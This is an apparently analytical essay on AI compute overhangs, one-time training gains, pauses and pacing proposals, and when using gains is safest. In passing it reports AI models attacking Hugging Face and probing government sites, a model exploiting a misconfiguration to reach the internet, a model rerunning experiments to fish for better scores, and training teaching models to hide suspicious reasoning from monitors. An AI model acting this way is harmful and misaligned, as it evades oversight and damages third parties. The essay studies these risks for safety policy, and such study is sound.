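Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be to double the overall rate of progress. If better methods normally supply half of all progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 3 times as fast. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

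If labour and computation for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and the computation stays fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a 2x to 3x speed-up requires 4x to 9x as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10x for today, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about 12x.

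These figures shrink if the company also gave its researchers more chips. Tadepalli argues that the company had a strong incentive to do so, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but chips for experiments are a separate input. Tadepalli attributes part of the acceleration to moving or renting chips, which is one of the eight gains already in the table.

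### Invention and engineering

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery on their own. Two models had to invent a training technique to match SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. SDPO trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, and Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

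Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. A generous reading would put Sol's result at 35%, but Sol's method slowed training and borrowed from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training but still fell short of it. Carrying out a known idea was therefore also difficult, at least for this technique.

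This result is compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, where people choose the problems and check the answers. It also covers a single task, whereas METR looked at a whole company. But the two studies suggest different forecasts for different gains. Today's models are worse at inventing new methods than at improving a program against a clear measure, and much of the work of using a one-time gain is improvement of this kind. To train in 4 bits, for example, engineers have to make the program faster without letting the loss rise, and speed and loss are both easy to measure.

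Other tests support the same conclusion. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speed-up. Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the NanoGPT contest scored by the number of training steps. The starting program takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the successful runs used techniques similar to published ones.

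Small experiments can be enough to develop pretraining improvements. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 he catalogued with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation to validate, because they did the same calculations more efficiently and couldn't change the result. These figures leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at full scale, so they understate how much computation the research required.

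Some gains show up only in large models. Sanderson and colleagues found that methods that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x in small tests. Methods that pay off mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse, and matched the baseline only as the models grew. An automated search confined to small models would tend to discard them. Even a good candidate eventually needs a full training run, which takes about three months no matter how many AI researchers there are.

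### What software can release, and what has to wait

Better software could bring several gains forward together on chips that companies already own:

- training in 4 bits with fewer layers left in higher precision
- programs that run closer to a chip's peak speed, especially in RL
- cheaper selection of tokens in sparse attention
- training across several sites with less communication
- looped layers and continuous reasoning
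- better ways to search and to check answers at run time

Research can also reduce the harm from repeating data, which would let developers get more from sparse models once they can serve them. But research can't replace manufacturing, and faster HBM, larger scale-up systems, 2-bit arithmetic circuits and more chips overall can't arrive until factories produce them. AI could shorten chip design, but a new leading-edge chip factory still takes four to five years. Running large numbers of AI researchers would also take chips from the supply used for experiments, training and customers.

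A sudden release of software gains alone would be noticeable but limited. Lower precision, better-tuned programs and looped layers multiply to at most 3.3x, or 2.2x after the discount for overlap. If computation is growing 3.55x a year and companies use these gains over three years, the two together increase effective compute about 4.6x a year. If automated research compresses the gains into one year, effective compute grows 7.8x that year and then returns to growing 3.55x a year. New discoveries could prolong the burst, and automated research would matter most for finding them, because what it might find isn't limited to the known gains.

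Several gains have arrived together before. Epoch AI compared capability trends for models with and without reasoning. On three of four measures, the best description was a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration. Heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more run-time computation all spread within the same few months, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

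Outsiders might learn of another such burst late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since proposed publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its chips. Publishing these figures regularly would reveal a shift of chips or labour into research months before the results appeared in a public model.

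## Does holding a gain back produce a jump later?

Automated research could bring several gains forward, but companies and governments could also hold gains back, for example by pausing large training runs or agreeing not to build models that reason outside text. Critics warn that the unused gains will accumulate and arrive all at once when such restrictions end. Whether they do depends on what happens while the restrictions are in place and on how they end.

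### Catching up or carrying on

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what follows a pause in ever-larger training runs. In the catch-up model, developers quickly return to where they would have been without the pause. In the resume model, progress restarts from where it stopped, at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years.

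The example in the table uses realistic numbers from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In the example, the score starts at zero, progress pauses for two years, and developers then have one year to recover the gains they missed.

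| Years since the pause began | No pause | Resume | Half catch-up | Full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| 4 | 56 | 28 | 42 | 56 |

In the third year, the score rises by 14 points in the resume model and by 42 in the full catch-up model, three times the normal speed. If developers recover a share c of the progress lost in a pause of P years, and take T years to do it, their speed during the recovery is

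1 + cP/T

times normal. Recovering everything in six months instead of a year would mean five times the normal speed. Even then, developers would only be back on the old curve, and never ahead of it.

AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models, and suggests asking how much worse GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. The Transformer already existed then, but developers had not worked out the right balance between model size and data, and few had experience with large training runs. The more of GPT-4's ability came from such knowledge, the less a developer could recover after a pause just by spending more.

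### What a jump requires

A jump requires the restriction to end suddenly. A government could let a cap on training computation expire on a fixed date, or repeal it after a shock such as a foreign breakthrough. A court could strike it down, or companies could find a way around it. AI Impacts suggests planning in advance for what comes after a cap, such as safety tests for large runs or a limit that rises gradually. If the limit rises slowly enough, developers can't use the unused gain all at once.

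A later jump also requires other inputs to keep growing while training is paused. If chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods during a pause, the first run afterwards can use both. But AI progress drives much of this growth. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, which is why AI Impacts considers a full catch-up even less realistic than it first appears.

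Holding a gain back produces a jump later only if developers can also quickly learn what they missed by waiting. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, because some problems appear only at scale. A team that skips the smaller run may have to find and fix those problems during the larger one.

The result also depends on whether companies stop training models or only stop releasing them. If they keep training, they lose none of this learning. The public would then see a jump when releases resumed, even though progress inside the companies had been smooth.

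### Warships and land speed records

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped for a while and then run faster than usual until it rejoined the old trend. He concluded that this is uncommon. The closest case was the land speed record, which few people have ever worked on. It partly caught up after an interruption but did not keep up the pace.

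A reader proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the building of battleships, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime. During the Second World War, the United States increased its aircraft carrier fleet about eightfold, by the reader's count, which gave less weight to smaller escort carriers. The reader argued that this looked like a stored gain, because a burst of shipbuilding put years of progress in aircraft to use.

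Heninger then found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show a catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. A naval specialist persuaded him not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had 30 large ones in 1945, even if there had been no treaties. Tonnage mostly measures how much a country spends on its navy, so even perfect data would show little about technology.

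The negative result should lower confidence in an automatic catch-up only slightly, because worldwide pauses in important technologies are rare and none of these cases closely resembles AI. In AI, developers can buy huge amounts of one input, computation, as soon as a rule changes.

### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

One critic of the overhang argument wrote in 2023 that a pause would slow all the inputs to AI progress because AI companies would demand less of them. Chip makers would invest less in research and new factories, investors would fund fewer data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. The critic also cited the chip shortage at the time, arguing that manufacturers who had been too cautious to meet demand during a boom would be even more cautious after losing their most ambitious customers.

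Several people replied that hardware would improve anyway. NVIDIA also sells graphics cards for games, and demand for running existing models would keep rising. Chip makers plan years ahead, so their research budgets would take a few years to fall. One person added that a pause would put many people off AI research only if it lasted at least five years and they expected it to go on longer.

Another reply estimated the possible jump after a three-year pause. If chips became 4x better with each of three generations, a dollar would buy 64x as much computation. Better methods might multiply that by another 64x, and a greater willingness to spend by 8x, for a total of about 32,000x. The figure for chips is far too high. At Nesov's 1.4x a year, a dollar buys only 2.7x as much computation after three years, and even at the 2x a year that Dally reports for single chips, the gain is 8x. A 64x gain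 in methods is 4x a year, which is within Epoch AI's range for software progress, but that range comes from years when researchers' computation for experiments was growing.

By 2026 the replies looked stronger on the main point, at least for a pause that stops only large training runs. Demand for running models is growing faster than the supply of chips, so manufacturers would still have buyers. Companies also order chips and start building data centres well ahead, so most other inputs would keep growing through a pause of a year or two. The critic's argument fits a longer or broader pause better. After five years, investors and researchers would have had time to leave, and the stored gain per year of delay would be smaller.

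### Do limits on computation make researchers more efficient?

A related worry is that a cap on computation would make researchers look harder for ways to use it well. One proponent of this view thought in 2023 that the leading laboratories were wasteful because they could always buy more chips, and asked why they hadn't moved straight to numbers with far fewer bits. If a cap forced developers to find better methods, and some of these also worked at large scale, developers would be more efficient when the cap ended than they would have been without it.

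Sceptics asked why companies would ignore such methods while they were racing each other. The easiest savings under a cap might also come from methods that developers had rejected because they work only in small models. Developers also didn't need a cap to start using shorter numbers. By 2026, NVIDIA had trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits, while computation was growing as fast as ever.

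DeepSeek is the best real-world test, because American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA weakened for the Chinese market. Even so, V3 needed only about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B.

Scarcity probably did push DeepSeek to adopt efficient methods sooner and more thoroughly. But mixtures of experts and 8-bit training both existed before the controls could have had much effect, and richer companies adopted them too. Scarcity is more likely to have encouraged the invention of compressed attention. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. The controls also haven't ended, so the case can't show what happens when a limit disappears.

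Josephson also gives a reason to expect fewer discoveries under a cap, which is that many of the best methods are clearly useful only in large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, appeared in 2019, but its value became clear only later because researchers first tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory. Josephson estimates that such methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives.

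The researcher Tom Davidson objected that others can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that better methods have kept appearing even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A cap on only the largest runs would allow such experiments, so better methods could still accumulate, as Lifland warned.

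### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August.

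The second halt came in September, after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with new safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. The company expects to have to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

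Neither halt was long enough to test the two models. If OpenAI made up all the progress lost in a two-week halt over the next three months, it would progress only 1.15 times as fast as normal during those months. Two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the uncertainty range for a single AI model's score is typically three to five points wide.

Both halts came shortly before a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. This gain is unlikely to be a catch-up from a burst of extra training after the halt, because OpenAI had already concluded by 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability.

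GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Cost fell faster than the usual trend. If the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13x a year, as Roodman estimated, it should fall about 1.7x in the 75 days between the releases. Recovering all 11 days of the second halt would raise that only to 1.8x. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps the shorter outputs that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises, or a benchmark that suits the new model.

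Broader measures don't show a jump either. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that the length of task its models could complete in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Those months include both halts, but Naam compares the growth with forecasts, not with OpenAI's earlier pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure, which would make a small catch-up even harder to see.

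The new safeguards may slow progress more than the lost weeks do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation for the model runs it covers. If the number of chips stays the same, those runs produce 17% less, a loss equal to almost two months of growth at 3.55x a year. OpenAI also says that moving its research into more secure systems has been very costly and caused delays. A halt that ends with stricter rules can leave a company progressing more slowly than before, which neither of the simple models allows for.

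### Which gains would build up

If a government capped large training runs, including reinforcement learning, for two years but did not restrict chip production, small experiments or the use of existing models, the cap would affect the eight gains in different ways.

| Gain | During the cap | When the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented | Companies keep buying chips to serve customers | They can move chips to training within weeks |
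| Links between chips | New racks arrive and run existing models | The next model can be much larger |
| Reinforcement learning | Developers build new tasks and graders | They can train existing models for longer within months |
| Sparser models | Small tests continue | One large run, at a size nobody has tried |
| Lower precision | Small tests improve the methods | One large run, with some risk of divergence |
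| Reasoning outside text | Research on small models continues | Minutes to one training run |
| Memory bandwidth | Operators use it at once | Little is left to release |
| Run-time computation | Users keep buying more | Little is left to release |

Chips and racks would build up most, because they have other uses in the meantime and companies can quickly turn them back to training. In Larsen and Dean's example, shifting chips back to research after a cap on it could alone give research 3.4x as much computation. Faster memory and run-time computation would leave less of the gain for the end of the cap, because people would go on using them and AI would keep getting more useful in the meantime.

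The size of the jump then depends mainly on whether companies keep spending more on chips. At 3.55x a year, training computation would normally grow 12.6x in two years. If spending stays flat, cheaper chips provide only about 2x. Unused training methods might multiply that by 1.3 to 3.3, so the first run after the cap could have 2.5x to 6.5x as much effective compute as the last run before it. The upper figure equals about 18 months of normal growth, but the developer would still be about 18 months behind where it would be without the cap. If companies instead kept buying chips on the old schedule to serve customers, the first run could reach 12.6 × 3.3, or about 42x. They would have caught up completely in computation and known methods, but would lack the experience of the runs they skipped.

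Even a large stored gain may take time to show up in capability. Developers deliberately used one when they expanded reinforcement learning, but Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that it brought no very large jumps. METR's time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024, but developers needed many months to turn the extra training into better models.

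Holding back a single one-time gain while everything else continues doesn't increase its maximum size, so the step from 8-bit to 4-bit training is worth about as much in 2032 as in 2026. The step would stand out more in 2032 if other growth had slowed by then.

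## Is it safer to use the gains early or late?

If a gain is worth about as much in 2032 as in 2026, the safest time to use it depends on when people will most need extra time. Early use means now, while researchers can still catch and correct most of a model's mistakes, and late use means during the period when AI systems take over AI research and progress may become much faster. Early use brings that period closer but leaves fewer unused gains to speed up progress once it begins.

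### The case for early use

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known case for early use in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better than a sudden one, and that people should avoid having only "one shot to get it right". He added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines (few years until AGI arrives) and a slow takeoff (a gradual step from the first AGI to far more capable successors). A slow takeoff would leave time to solve safety problems by experiment, and Altman argued that short timelines would make one more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang.

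One reader objected that in 2023 developers could still expand their computation enormously, so an early AGI would arrive with a large overhang. Later growth supports the objection, since Nesov estimates that the leading models of 2026 used about 60 times as much computation as GPT-4. Most one-time gains may be gone by about 2030, so an AGI that arrived later would have fewer left to release. The overhang argument is therefore a better reason to use up gains before AGI arrives than to make AGI arrive sooner.

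*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should give up some time now to have more during takeoff. The essay accepts that longer timelines might improve safety more than a slower takeoff would.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, estimated that making AI look a year more advanced might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year. Investment, better chips and the training of new researchers all take time, and an early one-year advance in AI speeds them up by less than a year. He also thought that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

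Christiano thought the effect offsets much of the harm of faster progress. But he did not conclude that developers should hurry, because he thought progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. He thought he might later change his mind about 2023 if good safety research turned out to need models that didn't exist yet. He considered it especially unhelpful to hold back obvious improvements with short lead times, such as having models reason step by step, because developers would add them very quickly later.

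Early use can also produce warnings while models are still fairly weak. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one warning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare. But a warning helps only if someone notices it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

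### The case for late use

We can be fairly certain of the time lost through early use, but the time regained depends on a forecast. Christiano was replying to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture. The essay argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should demand very strong evidence before speeding up public progress. It rejected two common excuses: that others will soon do the same work anyway, and that using up overhangs prevents surprises.

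One participant in the discussion that followed said that using up an overhang would clearly be good only if developers were almost certain to use it eventually and using it now did not bring forward any other progress. Early use could do this if, for example, impressive results attracted more investment or extra time with better models led to new discoveries. The expansion of reinforcement learning probably does not meet the second condition, since it helped produce agents whose revenue pays for more chips. Another participant rejected the idea that a negative effect should rule out an action regardless of its benefits, and the first participant then softened the claim.

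Conjecture also warned that small advances compound. Critics answered that they don't under steady exponential growth, where doubling capability today brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time. An early gain does more harm than that only if it also raises the growth rate.

Even a small rise matters. Suppose a milestone is five years away, computation grows 3.55x a year and a developer uses a 1.5x gain now. The milestone arrives about 4 months early. If the gain also attracts enough money to raise growth to 3.8x a year, it arrives almost 7 months early:

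5 − (5 · ln 3.55 − ln 1.5) / ln 3.8 ≈ 0.56 years

There is little direct evidence that faster progress now means slower progress later. One researcher looked for this effect in data on AI and other technologies and found that large advances did not slow later progress. The work was preliminary and unpublished, and most of the technologies it covered were not yet approaching a limit. One-time gains do have limits, so Christiano's effect is most likely to apply to them.

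Institutions also need time, and they can start using it long before the dangerous period. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that legislation becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts. Quarterly safety reports are of limited use if a model can become dangerous between two of them. A government that needs three years to set up an inspection agency can't make up for a late start by working harder in the final six months.

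### When early use breaks even

Suppose early use removes L years before the dangerous period and adds R years within it. Early and late use are then equally good if a year within the period is worth L/R years before it. In Christiano's example, L is one year and R is half a year, so a year within the period must be worth two years before it. The table covers other values of L and R.

| Time lost now | 3 months back later | 6 months back later | 9 months back later |
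|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2x | 1x | 0.7x |
| 1 year | 4x | 2x | 1.3x |
| 2 years | 8x | 4x | 2.7x |

If there is only a 50% chance of getting the time back, the expected return halves, so a late year would have to be worth twice as many early years. In Christiano's example, it would have to be worth four instead of two.

A rough model gives R for a one-time gain. At today's growth of 3.55x a year, computation doubles in 6.6 months, so using a gain equal to one doubling now brings the dangerous period 6.6 months closer. If developers saved the gain, they would use it during that period and shorten the period instead. If progress is twice as fast by then, measured on a logarithmic scale, the gain would shorten the period by only 3.3 months. Early use therefore gives up 6.6 months before the dangerous period and gains 3.3 months during it, the same ratio as in Christiano's example. If progress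 were five times as fast, early use would gain only 1.3 months, and a month during the period would have to be worth five earlier months for early use to break even.

In this model, the break-even value is the speed of late progress divided by the speed of progress now. A faster takeoff makes each month more valuable, but it also means that a gain saved for later removes fewer months when it is used.

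Which effect is larger depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. If it speeds up safety research as much as capability research, a late month contains proportionally more safety work, and early use is at least as safe as late use. But safety research may be harder to automate, because its results are often harder to check, and laws, inspections and public debate won't speed up much. In that case, early use is safer only if the better models available late make each month of research much more valuable.

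The return also disappears if developers would not have used the saved gain before the dangerous period ended. The trade is worse if early use attracts investment. In the five-year example, using the 1.5x gain early then loses 6.7 months instead of 3.8, but still returns only 1.9 months if late progress is twice as fast. This raises the break-even value from 2 to about 3.5.

None of these values is precise enough to settle the question for AI as a whole. Christiano's tenfold difference would cover every case in the table, but he was comparing 2023 with a period close to catastrophe. By late 2026 AI already did much of the leading companies' research, so the present may count as late. A developer gains less by trading time now for time later as the dangerous period gets closer.

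### How the proposals of 2026 would spend the time

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count, 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's signed it.

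Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. On that view, the slowdown would happen during the takeoff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft and doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself.

Others wanted action sooner. Geoffrey Irving argued in August that the situation was dangerous enough for a single laboratory to stop, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that AI companies pause immediately. In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment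 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the most detailed answer to the question of when time is worth most. It sets out four options, of which a government would choose either the second or the third:

1. A temporary pause on improving the best models. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computation to serve outside customers.
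2. Minimum shares of computation, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code the company publishes. That leaves 5% for capability research.
3. A rule that only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, may help with AI research.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate in advance.

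The AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if a government can run it well. A fixed limit on computation gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group wants more of that time to come late in an intelligence explosion, when moving too fast is riskier and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The third option provides more late time than the second, because a nine-month lag matters more when nine months bring more progress.

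In the group's illustration, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and safety rules reduce this to about 40%. With three companies, the 40% corresponds to a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. If the monthly risks are independent, the total risk at that limit reaches 40% after 17 months and 66% after three years. A longer takeoff therefore needs a lower monthly limit to keep the total risk from rising.

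The time available for delay is also limited. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped. Everyone in the group would start aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about starting today. Starting early would build experience and set a precedent, but it would use up some of the lead while AI is less dangerous. The lead might grow, though, if companies used the time to stop rivals from stealing their models.

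Leicht distinguishes pausing, which stops progress and later restarts it, possibly in a worse position, from pacing, which means choosing its speed. He describes three methods, which he would combine in sequence: limits on inputs such as computation, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress.

One-time gains affect limits on chips and limits on the speed of progress differently. A developer limited to 5% of its chips can still switch to 4-bit training and get perhaps 1.5 times as much from them. Under a speed limit, the same gain would use up four months of permitted growth, so the developer would have to slow down elsewhere. If regulators could measure progress accurately, a speed limit would stop stored gains from causing a jump in capability.

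*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* says that Leicht's earlier case against pausing counted a minimal compute overhang among the advantages of the present situation. It objects that Leicht treats a pause as a random draw from all the ways AI development could go. A well-designed pause could preserve some of the present advantages, but the overhang would be hard to keep small if companies kept buying chips.

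### How much delay is worthwhile?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberately limiting AI development. If restraint worked perfectly, he thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile. But people die, and other catastrophes can happen, while the world waits for the benefits of safe superintelligence. He puts this background risk at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilisation. On these figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

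Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and often favours much less delay. Under many assumptions, his best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He and Carlsmith disagree partly because they assume different death rates. Bostrom assumes 2.5% a year, which is more than three times Carlsmith's figure and which Carlsmith considers too high.

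In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the paper's viewpoint is the right one overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who gives weight to future generations has reason to accept more delay than Bostrom's model recommends, because those generations lose far more from extinction than from a late start.

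Bostrom sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy resembles the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. In *Introducing Plan A*, both countries raise a shared capability ceiling in the early 2030s and stop around the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level then work on alignment for years. The plan avoids much longer delays because treaties collapse, hidden chips keep running and better technology makes dangerous models cheaper to train.

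Carlsmith calculates that if better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computation would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause should slow the discovery of better methods, but automated research could speed it up. He therefore considers pauses of a few years much more practical than pauses of decades.

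### Judging each gain

Early use may be safer for some gains and late use for others. Four questions help distinguish them: whether developers can undo the change, whether the model's reasoning stays readable, whether the gain helps defenders as much as developers, and whether rivals will use it anyway. The answers in the table are judgements.

| Gain | Can developers undo it? | Does reasoning stay readable? | Who benefits? | Will rivals use it anyway? | Judgement |
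|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | With the next model | Yes | Mainly developers | Yes | Use early |
| Sparser models | With the next large model | Yes | Mainly developers | Yes, many already do | Use early |
| Memory bandwidth | Hardly, once buyers have the chips | Yes | Developers and defenders | Yes | Use early, with faster monitors |
| Links between chips | Hardly, once buyers have the racks | Yes | Mainly developers | Yes | Early within a site, later across sites |
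| Run-time computation | At once, by cutting budgets | Mostly | Anyone who can pay | Yes | Early, with defenders first |
| Reinforcement learning | By returning to an older model | Only if training doesn't penalise honest reasoning | Mainly developers | Yes | Small steps, with tests between them |
| Chips owned or rented | Within weeks or months | Yes | Depends on who gets them | Yes | Customers and safety research first |
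| Reasoning outside text | With difficulty, if products depend on it | No | Mainly developers | Perhaps | Don't use without a reliable way to read it |

Lower precision has the clearest case for early use. Companies already have suitable chips, the methods are public and the change doesn't make a model harder to interpret. If companies waited, they could still add the gain within months, and that could happen at the worst possible time. The case for sparser models is similar, but they need new server racks and a large training run, so they are less likely to cause a sudden jump in capability.

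One argument for keeping such gains in reserve is that a leading company could slow down for safety and still speed up again if a rival came close. Gains of 1.5x from lower precision and 1.3x from moving chips would almost double what it gets out of its research computation, which equals about six months of growth. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. But the rival may have the same reserves, and a company that fears losing is likely to use its own when safety work most needs time. It is therefore safer to treat the reserve as a few spare months than to rely on it to win a race.

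Faster memory and more run-time computation can help defenders find security flaws or let monitors check more of a model's work. Attackers can use them too, so it matters who gets them first. Developers could give security teams large run-time budgets before offering them to everyone. Faster output also leaves less time to intervene, so a monitor has to work at the same speed as the agent and be able to stop it automatically.

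Training across distant sites should wait until regulators can count a company's chips and check which sites work together, but faster links inside one site don't need to wait.

Reinforcement learning needs more care than its small remaining gain suggests, because training that punishes suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. The catch-up is mostly over, so holding back the rest would save little. Small increases with tests between them would preserve some of the benefit of early warning. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer, has proposed a similar "buffer" between large steps in capability to give people time to adapt.

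Chips are the hardest case because a company can take them back from customers and safety research as soon as a rule ends. The AI Futures Project compares computing capacity held back in this way to dry tinder, which could feed a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. To reduce this danger, Plan A includes an arrangement for destroying computing capacity if either side breaks the agreement. Within one country, gradually raising the share of capacity allowed for research, with audited records, would be a less drastic protection.

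Whether rivals will use a gain depends partly on what the leader does. According to the AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using methods that American companies discovered. A gain that a leader uses early may therefore reach its rivals early too. This matters more for a new method that only one company knows than for lower precision, whose recipes are already public.

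Carlsmith argues that the race to build superintelligence need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have good reason to go slowly too. If the rival rushes, you may prefer to rush as well. Expecting everyone to use a dangerous gain can therefore make it more likely that they will.

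### Gains that developers might never use

A third option for reasoning outside text is not to use it at all. Early use weakens monitoring while researchers are still learning how to monitor models. Late use would remove readable reasoning when models are most capable of hiding their intentions. The extra speed does not make up for the loss in either case unless another method of oversight can replace monitoring of readable reasoning.

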